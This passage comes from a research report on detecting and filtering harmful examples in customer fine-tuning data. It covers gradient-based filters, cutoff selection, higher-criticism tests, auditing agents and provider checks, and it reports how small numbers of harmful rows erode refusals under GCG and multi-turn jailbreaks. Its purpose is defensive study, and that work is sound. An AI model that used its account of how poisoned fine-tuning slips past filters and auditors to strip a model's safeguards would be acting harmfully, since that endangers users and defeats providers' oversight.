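There is also little agreement on what the damaging rows look like. Of the 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF ranked worst for Llama-3.1, 872 had answers written as lists of points, compared with 276 in an average sample. Their answers were also more than twice as long as usual. In *Follow the Gradient*, the examples with the most damaging gradients tended to be direct answers, simple coding tasks and failed attempts to run code, and they were clearly shorter than the rest in six of 11 subsets. The researchers call these patterns only suggestive. No simple rule about format would reproduce either ranking.

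### Removing a fifth of a large dataset

*Follow the Gradient* also applied SimpleLoRIF to Tulu 3, an instruction dataset with 939,343 examples. It used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to compare the examples' gradients with those of 43,469 known unsafe responses. Scoring took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. The paper then removed the 20% of examples (about 188,000) with gradients most similar to those of the unsafe responses and called the remainder SafeTulu.

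They measured safety mainly with GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to add to a harmful prompt so that the model complies. As controls, they removed either a random 20% of the data or the 20% that a language model rated least safe.

| Model | ASR, full data | Random removal | Language model as judge | SafeTulu | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% | 10.7 | 22% |
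| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% | 7.7 | 20% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% | 7.0 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% | 4.7 | 40% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and covers only the three smaller models. The largest drop in percentage points is 10.7. The 8-billion-parameter model has a larger relative drop, but random removal accounts for 2.0 points of its 4.7-point drop. Against a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, SafeTulu lowered the ASR by 3 to 7 points.

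The gradient filter also removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets made for safety training, twice the overall rate, and at least some of these were refusals. The same confusion between refusals and harmful answers lowered other gradient scores in *DATE-LM*. Safety improved despite these removals, but a filter that kept the refusals might have done better.

### Why such a file has no true λ

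The contamination ratio is well defined only if each row is either harmful or benign, but rows differ by degree in how much misalignment they cause. Paulo and colleagues sorted the bad career advice by influence and trained on one tenth of it (590 examples) at a time. The most influential tenth gave a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential gave one about 20 points lower. The rate fell fairly steadily in between, with no obvious gap between damaging and harmless examples.

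Suppose the effects of 1,000 rows on refusals add up and follow a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1, where a positive effect weakens refusals. If every row above 0 counts as damaging, λ is 54% (540 rows). With a cutoff of 1 it is 18% (184 rows), and with a cutoff of 2 it is 3% (29 rows). None of these values of λ is the correct one. Deleting the worst 46 rows would bring the file's total effect to about zero, although nearly 500 mildly damaging rows would remain.

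The ratio would also change with the model. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores worked best for filtering the training data of the model used to compute them. However, SafeTulu's scores carried over from a small Qwen model to Llama and Olmo, so general damage to refusals may depend less on the model than emergent misalignment does.

Zhang and colleagues start from the same mixture model as Choi and colleagues, but they write it without λ:

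P = P_harmful + P_benign

The omission may be a slip, since the two parts no longer add up to a probability distribution. But their method works without λ, because it ranks every row and deletes a fixed share of them. Their explanation is that all training examples together push the model towards compliance, some more than others.

Some evidence suggests that the damage is concentrated in a small group of rows. *Follow the Gradient* cites an experiment by He and colleagues (2024) in which training on 100 selected benign examples gave an ASR above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. This shows that a few examples can be enough to do the damage, but not that the others are harmless. Deleting the selected rows and training on the rest is a better test of whether the others are harmless. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the worst-ranked 2,000 of 10,000 Alpaca rows, Llama-3's HarmBench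 ASR after fine-tuning fell from 21.5% to 5.5%, close to the original 3.5%. The same cut to Dolly lowered it only from 77.5% to 56.5%. Either the damage in Dolly is spread across many more rows, or the ranking missed many of the worst ones.

The best amount to delete depends on the filter as well as the data. The SafeTulu experiments varied the share removed from Tulu 3 and measured the GCG success rate for Llama 3.2 1B.

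| Share removed | Examples removed | ASR, language model as judge | ASR, gradient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 47,000 | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 94,000 | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 188,000 | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 376,000 | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Both filters helped at first, but removing more data made the model less safe than it was with the full dataset. The researchers suggest that the language-model judge ran out of damaging examples after removing about 10% of the data and began to remove data that supported safety. The gradient filter probably reached the same point later, given how much safety data it had already deleted at 20%. Each figure is an average of only three training runs on one small model, so the exact turning points are uncertain and could be very different for a customer's file.

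## How can a filter be set when the harmful share is unknown?

A provider that doesn't know the harmful share can choose a cutoff based on the false-positive rate it will accept, or it can delete suspicious rows and retrain until the model passes a safety test. GradShield takes the second approach. One round of deletion was enough when 10% or 30% of 1,000 examples were harmful, but its published tests include no file with a harmful share below about 9%. When harmful examples are rarer than that, it can be easier to detect that a file is contaminated than to identify the harmful rows.

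### Why one cutoff doesn't suit every file

The best cutoff depends on λ because a borderline score is more likely to come from a benign row when nearly every row is benign. Suppose a filter's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for benign rows and 3 for harmful ones. To make as few mistakes as possible, the provider should flag a score s when harmful rows with that score outnumber benign ones:

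λ × p(s | harmful) > (1 − λ) × p(s | benign)

For these two distributions, the rule gives

cutoff = 1.5 + ln((1 − λ)/λ) / 3

The best cutoff is 1.78 at λ = 30% and 3.03 at λ = 1%. The table shows the results when a provider applies each cutoff to both kinds of file, each with 10,000 rows.

| Cutoff | λ | Harmful examples | Harmful rows missed | Benign rows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 30% | 3,000 | 335 | 261 |
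| 1.78 | 1% | 100 | 11 | 370 |
| 3.03 | 30% | 3,000 | 1,538 | 9 |
| 3.03 | 1% | 100 | 51 | 12 |

A cutoff tuned for a harmful share (λ) of 1% misses half of the harmful rows when the share is actually 30%. If the share is 1% and the Provider uses the cutoff tuned for 30%, which is 1.78, the filter flags 370 benign rows to catch 89 harmful ones. A provider might still prefer this, since it leaves 11 harmful rows in the file, compared with 51 under the cutoff tuned for 1%. If missing a harmful row is about 42 times as bad as deleting a benign one, 1.78 is the best cutoff at λ = 1%. The provider therefore has to decide how to weigh the two mistakes as well as estimate λ.

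The scores can also change from file to file. SAFT derives its direction from the user's own data, so a score of 25 in one file may mean something quite different in another.

### Labelled samples, fixed shares and fixed scores

One solution is to label a sample of the data and choose the cutoff that works best on it. Choi and colleagues tune SAFT on 100 labelled examples. If the sample has the same harmful share as the file, it contains 10 to 30 harmful examples at the ratios they tested. At λ = 1% it contains one on average, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. Such a sample gives a rough idea of the false-positive rate but almost no information about recall. Getting 30 harmful examples at λ = 1% would require labelling about 3,000 rows. Hu and colleagues consider it impractical to label a validation set for every customer's file.

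Deleting a fixed share requires no labels, but it has the same limits as deleting a fixed number of rows. If a provider deletes 20% of every file, at least a third of the harmful rows remain when λ = 30%, and at least 95% of the deleted rows are benign when λ = 1%.

A fixed score suits filters that judge each row separately, such as guard models, better. The provider can set it using benign data alone, for example at the score that only 1% of checked benign rows exceed. The false-positive rate then stays near 1% at any λ, if new customers' benign rows resemble the checked ones. Hu and colleagues doubt that one fixed score can work across customers, because customers' data vary so much. Ham and colleagues' results support that concern, since their filter's false-positive rate ranged from 0.1% on news items to 23.0% on general instructions.

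### How GradShield searches for a cutoff

GradShield instead works out the cutoff from each file's own scores, then checks the choice by training a model. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the whole file and test its safety. If it passes, release it.
2. If it fails, compute the GradShield score of every row.
3. Fit one normal distribution (a Gaussian) to the scores, and then a mixture of two. Use the mixture if its log-likelihood is higher by more than a set margin.
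4. With one Gaussian, set the cutoff at the mean plus two standard deviations. With two, set it at the highest score in the lower-scoring group.
5. Delete the rows above the cutoff, fine-tune the original model on the rest, and test both its safety and its performance on the user's task.
6. If the model is unsafe, fit the distributions again to the remaining rows and lower the cutoff. If it is safe but does the task badly, raise the cutoff.
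7. If no cutoff passes both tests within a set number of rounds, reject the job.

The first step protects customers with clean files, because GradShield deletes nothing if the fine-tuned model passes the test.

The printed algorithm seems to contain an error. It keeps only rows with scores between a lower bound and the cutoff, and it raises the lower bound after a failed task test. That would remove the safest rows, but according to the paper's text, this step should keep more data.

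Hu and colleagues tested the search on their 1,000-example mixtures of dialogue summaries and LAT-Harmful pairs. Without a filter, the attack success rate was at least 95% at every ratio. They ran a second round only for the three highest ratios.

| λ | Harmful examples | ASR after one round | ASR after two rounds | Summary quality after the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1% | – | 0.53 |
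| 30% | 300 | 2% | – | 0.54 |
| 50% | 500 | 26% | 1% | 0.52 |
| 70% | 700 | 45% | 0% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 900 | 95% | 25% | 0.51 |

The first cutoff did worse as the harmful share rose, possibly because it relied on a single Gaussian. When most rows are harmful, the mean score is close to the harmful average, so a cutoff two standard deviations above the mean deletes almost nothing. A 25% ASR after two rounds would presumably fail most safety tests, so the provider would have to search again or reject the job. Each extra round requires another fine-tuning run, so a four-epoch job can take as many as 13 epochs of computing after two rounds.

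The last column shows a weakness in the task test, which a filter could pass even after deleting several hundred benign rows. The model scored 0.51 at λ = 90%, where the file contained only 100 summaries, and 0.53 at λ = 10%, where it contained 900. The model apparently learns most of what it can about this task from 100 summaries.

### Files with only a few harmful rows

At λ = 1%, a file of 1,000 rows has ten harmful rows, which may be too few for the mixture to fit as a separate group. If so, GradShield would use the single Gaussian. The next table shows that this isn't necessarily a problem. It covers a hypothetical file of 10,000 rows in which benign and harmful scores are each normally distributed with equal spread, and the harmful average is five standard deviations above the benign average.

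| λ | Harmful examples | Cutoff (standard deviations above benign average) | Harmful rows deleted | Benign rows deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 2.0 | 10 | 212 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.3 | nearly all | 111 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 4.1 | 814 | 0 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 6.5 | 200 | 0 |

The single Gaussian works best when harmful rows are rare. As they become more common, they raise the mean and the standard deviation, which pushes the cutoff above most of their scores. With a gap of three standard deviations instead of five, the rule would miss about 19 of the 100 harmful rows at λ = 1%. Real GradShield scores may not be normal, so these figures only illustrate how the rule behaves.

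A greater danger when the harmful share is low is that the mixture model separates two kinds of benign rows. If half the file is maths problems and half is summaries, the two tasks may have different average scores, and splitting them could improve the fit more than separating ten harmful rows would. The procedure would then delete an entire task. The task test should catch this, but only if it covers both tasks.

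The search also depends on the safety test. Hu and colleagues assume a "gold standard" test that accurately measures how safe the model is, and they exclude models that behave badly only under special conditions. The models trained on poisonous fish recipes would break this assumption, so the search would end at the first step.

An unsafe model can also pass the test by chance. Suppose the test has 100 harmful questions and the provider accepts up to five harmful answers. A model that answers 8% of such questions harmfully would pass about 18% of the time. Each new round of the search gives an unsafe model another opportunity to pass.

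### Finding contamination by reading a sample

The simplest way to check whether a file is contaminated is to read some of it. If a reviewer reads m random rows, the chance of seeing at least one harmful row is

1 − (1 − λ)^m

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful row, a reviewer has to read 29 randomly chosen rows if the harmful share λ is 10%, 299 if it is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. At a minute per row, that takes about half an hour, five hours and 50 hours respectively. If the reviewer recognises only 80% of harmful rows, the number at λ = 1% rises to 373.

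The formula treats the file as very large. In a real file of any size, the share a reviewer has to read depends on the number of harmful rows. With 100 harmful rows, reading about 3% of the file gives a 95% chance of finding at least one, but with ten, the reviewer has to read about 26% for the same chance.

Finding no harmful rows in a sample is weak evidence that a file is safe. A reviewer who reads 299 rows and sees no harm can conclude with 95% confidence that λ is below 1%. But a file of 10,000 rows could still contain almost 100 harmful examples, and 100 were enough to remove nearly all refusals in the GradShield experiments.

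Reading flagged rows is a much more efficient way to find harmful ones than reading random rows. In a file of 10,000 rows with ten harmful ones, the filter with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate flags about 209 rows. A reviewer would have to read about 60 of them for a 95% chance of finding a harmful one, compared with about 2,600 rows picked at random from the whole file.

### Detecting a mixture without identifying its members

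Statistics offers a way to test for contamination without reading anything. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young researcher who runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey suggested measuring how far the number of significant results exceeds what chance would produce, and called this second level of testing "higher criticism":

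HC = √N × (fraction significant − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Here N is the number of tests and α is the significance level. The young researcher's score is −0.43, and Tukey would have wanted at least 2.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, extended this by taking the highest HC over a range of significance levels. For a fine-tuning file, each row would need a p-value, which is the probability that a benign row scores at least as high. The provider sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, p₁ to p_N, and computes

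HC* = maximum over i of √N × (i/N − pᵢ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

At the filter's 2% false-positive rate, HC is 6.3 when 100 of 10,000 rows are harmful, but only 0.6 when ten are. Stricter levels can reveal the smaller group. If eight of the ten harmful rows score higher than all but 1 in 10,000 benign rows, about nine rows score above that level, compared with the one expected if every row were benign, and HC there is 8.

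A single extreme benign row can also produce a high value, so Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring p-values below 1/N. Their 2015 paper, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, gives simulated limits for this version. In clean data it exceeds about 3.2 in 5% of cases and about 5.0 in 0.1%. These limits barely change between 1,000 and 125,000 values, so a provider could use almost the same limit for every file. The limit of 5.0 would be sensible, because 3.2 would raise a false alarm for about 50 of every 1,000 clean files.

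In one of their simulations, a million values come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but 1,000 of them (λ = 0.1%) average two standard deviations higher than the rest. Over 100 repetitions, the statistic clearly separated these sets from sets with no raised values. Yet most of the 1,000 could not be identified individually. In a clean set, about 233 values exceed 3.5 by chance. The raised values add about 67, which is good evidence of a mixture because it is over four times the usual random variation in that count. But only 22% of the values above 3.5 are raised, and 933 of the 1,000 raised values are below it.

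Donoho and Jin describe the limits of detection for very large N. They write the harmful share as λ = N^(−β) and the gap between the averages as √(2r ln N). A larger β means rarer harmful rows, and a larger r means a wider gap. Detection is possible if

- r > β − 1/2, when β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is between 3/4 and 1

Identifying the individual rows requires r > β. A cutoff of √(2q ln N) has roughly N^(1−q) benign rows above it, and there are N^(1−β) harmful rows in the file. Most rows above the cutoff are harmful only if q > β, and most harmful rows are above it only if r > q. When r is between the detection boundary and β, a provider could know that a file is contaminated but have no good way to clean it by score alone.

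In the million-value example, β is 0.5 and r is about 0.14, which is between the boundaries. Identifying the raised values would take a gap of about 3.7 standard deviations. For ten harmful rows in 10,000, the formula gives a detection limit of about 2.1 standard deviations, which is far too low for such a small file. With that gap, on average fewer than one of the ten rows would score above the level that one benign row reaches by chance.

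A provider's main obstacle is that higher criticism requires a known distribution of benign scores. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) proposes tests that don't need one. Without such a test, an unusual customer can look like a harmful one. If the filter's false-positive rate on a customer's data is 3% instead of the usual 2%, a clean file of 10,000 rows produces about 300 flags, more than the 288 expected at the usual rate from a file of the same size with 100 harmful rows.

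This choice made a large difference when Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to gene data from leukaemia patients. When they assumed a normal distribution for genes with no effect, the p-value for the whole dataset was about 0.00005. When they estimated the distribution by shuffling the data, it was about 0.01, which is still significant but about 200 times larger.

### Auditing agents

A language model can also investigate the whole fine-tuning job. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 access to the dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned model. Claude chose which tools to use, then rated the job's risk from 0 to 10. The researchers audited eight harmful fine-tuned models and five benign ones, 20 times each, and counted a job as harmful if its rating was above a cutoff.

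| What the agent could use | Detection with no false positives | Detection at a 1% false-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Individual training rows only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training rows and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus a safety test adapted to the data | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| Training rows, questions and a summary of the whole dataset | 41.9% | 43.7% | 0.833 |
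| All of these, plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The best detection rate is 56.2%, or 90 of 160 audits. This result is stronger than it may seem, because the researchers chose harmful datasets that ordinary moderation of individual rows doesn't catch. The 1% false-positive rate is much less certain, because it is based on a single false alarm in 100 benign audits. A filter strict enough to avoid that false alarm would detect only 6.2% of the harmful datasets. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is about 0.2% to 5.4%, and the true uncertainty is greater because the benign audits cover only five models.

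One of the eight datasets contained 1% harmful data. The agent had trouble finding it by reading individual rows, but succeeded once it had a tool that summarised the whole dataset in chunks. Reading rows was unlikely to work because audits lasted about 20 turns and each request showed one row. Even an agent that spent all 20 turns reading random rows would have had only an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one.

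Combining several audits made the results more stable. Egler and colleagues had a second agent review ten audits of the same job and give a final rating. When the audits used only training rows and questions to both models, this review raised the detection rate with no false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%.

Some of the agent's false alarms were partly right. For example, it gave a high rating to a model fine-tuned on harmless Kashmiri text, and that model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Whether the rating counts as an error depends on whether the provider wants to identify harmful users or unsafe models.

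Harmful jobs are hard to flag accurately when they are rare, just as harmful rows are. If 1 in 100 jobs is harmful, an auditor with 56.2% detection and a 1% false-positive rate will flag a set of jobs of which about 36% are harmful. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, that share falls to about 5%. The researchers also expect that determined users could learn to evade the auditor.

### What fine-tuning providers document

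A 2025 version of Microsoft's Azure documentation describes checks before and after training. Azure first scans the uploaded data and fails the job if it detects harmful content above a set severity level. The customer receives a message naming the types of harm, such as violence or self-harm, and doesn't pay for the failed job. After training, Azure tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it.

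Azure uses a fixed score, the severity level, to reject the job instead of deleting rows. This avoids having to decide how many rows to remove, but it risks rejecting many clean files. If one flagged row were enough to fail a job, a scan that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 benign rows would reject 63% of clean files with 10,000 rows.

OpenAI seems to have used similar checks. In thread titles on OpenAI's developer forum from August to October 2025, users reported that OpenAI had rejected training files as unsafe, including one that had passed its public moderation API, and that a job had failed because the model produced unsafe outputs. These are complaints, not documentation, but they suggest that OpenAI's file check was stricter than the public API.

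OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, a change it announced on May 7, 2026. Its guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the platform as closed to new users. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to create fine-tuning jobs on July 2, 2026, and the remaining customers will lose it on January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. Tessl (2026), a software company's blog, reports that businesses can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock.

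## How much safety is lost to the harmful examples a filter misses?

Missing a few harmful examples can reduce a model's safety very little or a great deal. In one experiment, two filters each left nine harmful examples in a file of about 41,700 rows. After training, one model complied with 5% of harmful test prompts and the other with 50%. Part of that gap is probably due to chance, because the test had only 20 prompts. Filters that missed fewer harmful examples generally produced safer models, but there is no fixed number that is safe to miss.

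### Filtering and retraining at about 0.2% contamination

Pan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on their two UltraChat mixtures, then removed the 100 rows each filter ranked most suspicious and trained again. They used four epochs and a batch size of one, so each remaining harmful row was the only example in four gradient steps.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR). The counts of harmful examples left after filtering are calculated from the reported recall, assuming 66 harmful examples for XSTest-Response.

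| Training data | Harmful examples left, ToxicChat | ASR, Llama-3 | ASR, Gemma-2 | Harmful examples left, XSTest-Response | ASR, Llama-3 | ASR, Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign only | 0 | 66.7% | 83.3% | 0 | 0% | 70% |
| Unfiltered | 97 (λ = 0.23%) | 93.3% | 90.0% | 66 (λ = 0.16%) | 50% | 100% |
| After OpenAI Moderation | 81 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 47 | 25% | 45% |
| After Llama Guard 3 | 64 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 9 | 50% | 30% |
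| After GradSafe | 51 | 93.3% | 86.7% | 21 | 25% | 60% |
| After WildGuard | 51 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 7 | 15% | 20% |
| After DABUF | 46 (Llama-3), 45 (Gemma-2) | 86.7% | 66.7% | 9 (Llama-3), 13 (Gemma-2) | 5% | 15% |

Models fine-tuned on the unfiltered data had an attack success rate 7 to 50 points higher than models fine-tuned on only the benign data, even though harmful examples made up about 0.2% of the unfiltered rows.

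On ToxicChat, filtering did little to reduce the attack success rate (ASR). Every filter left at least 45 harmful examples in the data, and Llama-3's ASR stayed between 86.7% and 96.7%. Each rate comes from 30 test prompts, and the 95% interval around the lowest filtered rate (70% to 95%) mostly overlaps the interval around the unfiltered rate (79% to 98%). The largest improvement was Gemma's drop from 90.0% to 66.7% with DABUF, a difference of seven prompts.

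The XSTest-Response results are more encouraging. Averaged over both models, the ASR was 75% without a filter, 39% with the two filters that left 21 or 47 harmful examples, and 23% with the three that left 13 or fewer. These averages are better evidence than any single result in the table because the individual rates vary a lot.

The benign-only results are a poor guide to how safe a perfectly filtered model would be. On XSTest-Response, all five filtered Gemma models were safer than the benign-only one, even though their training data still contained harmful examples. This is probably because the mixtures also include refusals, 121 for XSTest-Response and 127 for ToxicChat. The benign-only set lacks these refusals because, in the paper's notation, it is UltraChat alone.

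### Two filters that each missed nine examples

Llama Guard 3 and DABUF each found 57 of the 66 XSTest-Response examples and missed nine, about 0.02% of the remaining rows. Yet Llama-3's attack success rate was 50% after fine-tuning on the data filtered by Llama Guard and 5% after fine-tuning on the data filtered by DABUF.

One explanation is that the two filters missed different examples. Both must have caught at least 48 of the harmful rows, but the nine that each missed could be entirely different. DABUF ranks rows by how closely their gradients match those of confirmed harmful examples, so the ones it misses should push the model less in that direction. Nine fully compliant answers could also do a lot of damage, since Qi and colleagues raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 50% by fine-tuning it on ten.

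The other filters make this explanation less convincing. OpenAI's moderation API left 47 harmful examples, but Llama-3's ASR afterwards was only 25%. For content alone to explain these results, the API would have had to catch most of the dangerous examples that Llama Guard missed, despite being much worse at finding harmful examples overall.

Each filter also deleted 43 benign rows, possibly different ones. If Llama Guard had deleted mostly refusals, it would have removed about a third of the file's safety examples. But in *DATE-LM*, gradient scores confused refusals with harmful answers far more often than guard models did, so this should have affected DABUF's model more. DABUF may instead have deleted UltraChat rows that weaken refusals, though 43 rows in over 41,000 would have to be unusually damaging to have such a large effect.

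The remaining possible explanation for the gap is chance. The two models gave 10 and 1 harmful answers to 20 prompts, so the 95% intervals for their rates are 30% to 70% and 1% to 24%. If both models were equally safe, the choice of prompts would produce a gap this large only about once in 300 tries. That figure overstates the evidence because this pair of filters has the largest gap of the ten possible pairs.

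It also leaves out variation between training runs, and Pan and colleagues report no repeated runs. When Hu and colleagues repeated training on identity-shift data five times, the ASR had a standard deviation of 11.6 points without a defence and 25.4 points after filtering with Llama Guard. If the standard deviation here were 25.4 points, the ASRs for two equally good filters would differ by 45 points or more about one time in five. If it were 11.6 points, they would differ that much less than one time in 100.

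Gemma's result also suggests that the 50% is partly bad luck. After Llama Guard's filtering, both models were trained on the same file, which still contained nine harmful examples. Gemma's ASR fell from 100% to 30%, while Llama-3's didn't change. Several training runs with each file would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Were the models safe to begin with?

It isn't clear whether either model had any safety training before fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues use the names of the base models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The versions that Meta and Google trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests have "Instruct" or "it" in their names. Gemma's high benign-only rates also fit a base model, although long training on UltraChat might have weakened earlier safety training.

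If these were base models, they learned to refuse mainly from the fine-tuning data. The experiment would measure how much harmful examples interfere with learning to refuse, rather than how much they weaken refusal behavior a model already has. A safety-trained model might lose less safety from nine missed examples.

The models in *DATE-LM* also appear to lack safety training. Pythia-1B belongs to a family released without it, and the names of the two Llama models again match base versions. The GradShield experiments did use safety-trained models, and filtering cut their ASR from 98% to 1%, but Hu and colleagues don't report how many harmful examples remained. So none of these experiments shows how a small, known number of missed examples affects a model that reliably refuses.

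### Other tests with a known remainder

In its retraining test, *DATE-LM* removes only the 30 highest-ranked rows from each file, which leaves many harmful examples in place. The clearest case is JailbreakBench, with 70 harmful examples among about 10,000 rows. LESS ranked all 70 above every benign row on both 1-billion-parameter models, so exactly 40 harmful examples remained (0.4% of the data).

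| Model | ASR, benign only | ASR, 70 harmful examples | ASR, 40 left after LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 33.3% | 38.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.3% | 52.7% | 47.3% |

Removing 30 of the 70 harmful examples apparently made one model less safe and the other as safe as when it was trained only on benign data. All 70 had raised the ASR by only 5.4 points in each model, so random variation could easily hide the effect of removing some of them. The benchmark averages five rounds of answers from each trained model, which doesn't capture differences between training runs.

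Similar oddities appear throughout the test, which covers four filters, three models and three datasets. Eight of the 36 filtered models had a higher ASR than the same model without filtering. On JailbreakBench, Pythia had a higher ASR with each of the four filters than with none. We can learn little from a single retraining run when the harmful examples have a small effect, so these results don't show that the filters did damage.

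Pan and colleagues also ran a test that defined "harmful" more broadly. They mixed 10,000 biographies, each labelled with an occupation, with 150 biographies of female physicians wrongly labelled as nurses (λ = 1.5%). They measured bias as the difference between the shares of male and female physicians that the model identified correctly.

| Training data | Biased examples left, Llama-3 | Gap, Llama-3 | Biased examples left, Gemma-2 | Gap, Gemma-2 |
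|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Unfiltered | 150 | 0.16 | 150 | 0.08 |
| After DABUF | 89 | 0.14 | 83 | 0.02 |
| After text-embedding filter | 100 | 0.28 | 100 | 0.04 |

With 83 biased examples left, Gemma was no more biased than the model trained on unbiased data, but Llama-3 kept most of its bias with 89 left. The text-embedding filter, which compares the meaning of each row with that of biased examples, halved Gemma's gap but made Llama-3's much larger. The researchers suggest that it removed correct examples along with biased ones, making the task harder to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because the filter removed the same rows for both models.

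### Why SAFT beat perfect filtering

In another experiment, a filter that left hundreds of harmful examples produced a safer model than one that left none. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on filtered versions of their λ = 30% set, which had 900 harmful examples out of 3,000. The harmfulness score was 29.6% after filtering with SAFT and 32.0% after removing exactly the examples labelled harmful (their "oracle" method).

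SAFT correctly flags 530 harmful examples and wrongly flags 452 benign ones. Removing them leaves 2,018 rows, of which 370 (18%) are harmful. These figures are for SAFT with one singular vector. The final filter may have used up to four, but with two or four vectors, 15% to 18% of the remaining rows would still be harmful.

The amount of training data doesn't explain the difference, since the oracle kept 2,100 rows. Chance might explain some of it. The standard deviation of SAFT's score over three runs was 0.8 points, which is small next to the 2.4-point gap, but the paper doesn't report one for the oracle.

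A more interesting explanation, which Choi and colleagues favour, is that SAFT removed some damaging pairs with benign labels that the oracle kept. A rough calculation supports them:

- Deleting all 900 harmful rows lowered the score by 8.9 points, from 40.9% to 32.0%. At that rate, deleting 530 of them should lower it by about 5.2 points.
- SAFT lowered the score by 11.3 points, which leaves about 6 points for the 452 benign rows it deleted.
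- Random deletion of the same number of rows would remove about 295 harmful rows and 687 benign ones. It lowered the score by 3.4 points, and the harmful rows account for about 2.9 of those.

By this estimate, the benign rows that SAFT deleted did over ten times as much damage as a larger random group of benign rows. The estimate assumes that the effects of rows add up, and the scores vary by a point or two between runs, so the true ratio could be very different. Still, deleting the false positives probably produced much of SAFT's safety gain. Some of these benign rows may therefore have been worth deleting, even though they lowered SAFT's precision to 54%.

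How harm is measured matters too, because some answers don't fit either of the moderation model's two labels well. When asked how to burn down a building, the SAFT model called it a serious crime, but also advised anyone who felt they had to do it to consult a professional first. A score of 29.6% means nearly three in ten answers were still harmful by this measure, so beating the oracle doesn't make the model safe.

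A stricter threshold lowered the score further, to 26.3%, but discarded more than half of the data. Answers to benign questions stayed about as close to the reference answers as before. SAFT reduced harm unevenly across the 14 categories in BeaverTails. The score fell by almost half for both terrorism and controversial political topics, and fell least for privacy violations. A provider that looked only at the average could overlook a category in which the filter misses most of the damaging rows.

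### From a tolerance to a required recall

Suppose that a provider has decided it can tolerate K missed harmful examples. A file of N rows contains λN harmful ones, and a filter with recall r misses (1 − r)λN of them on average. To keep that number at or below K, the filter needs

r ≥ 1 − K / (λN)

Only the number of harmful examples matters here, so a larger file needs higher recall at the same contamination ratio. The table uses K = 10 and λ = 1%. Its last column allows for chance variation, because a filter that misses ten harmful examples on average will miss more than ten in about 40% of files.

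| Rows | Harmful examples | Recall needed to miss 10 on average | Recall needed for a 95% chance of missing at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 90% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 99.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.94% |

A filter with recall r leaves K or fewer harmful examples on average if the file contains at most K / (1 − r) of them. WildGuard detected 59 of the 66 harmful examples in XSTest-Response. At that recall, a file could contain up to 94 harmful examples, and ten or fewer would remain on average. The best recall on ToxicChat was 53.6%, which lowers the limit to 21.

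A relative measure can hide how many harmful examples remain after filtering. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), which compares ways of finding mislabelled training data, measures the errors left after cleaning as a share of the original errors, which equals the detector's miss rate. A miss rate of 10% leaves 10 harmful examples in a file that had 100, but 1,000 in a file that had 10,000.

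To raise a filter's recall, the provider has to lower its threshold, which also removes more benign rows. If the filter's scores are normally distributed and the harmful average is three standard deviations above the benign one, raising recall from 90% to 99% raises the false-positive rate from 4% to 25%. At 99% recall, the filter would delete nearly 25,000 benign rows from the file of 100,000 to find 990 harmful ones.

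Such high recall is also hard to verify. Even a filter that misses nothing must be tested on 299 harmful examples to show with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 99%.

### Why the tolerable number isn't fixed

K = 10 is only an illustration. Ten harmful examples did serious damage when Qi and colleagues used no benign data, but in the GradShield experiments, 100 red-teaming examples mixed with dialogue summaries raised the ASR only to 16%. K could therefore be below ten or above 100, depending on the harmful examples and training settings.

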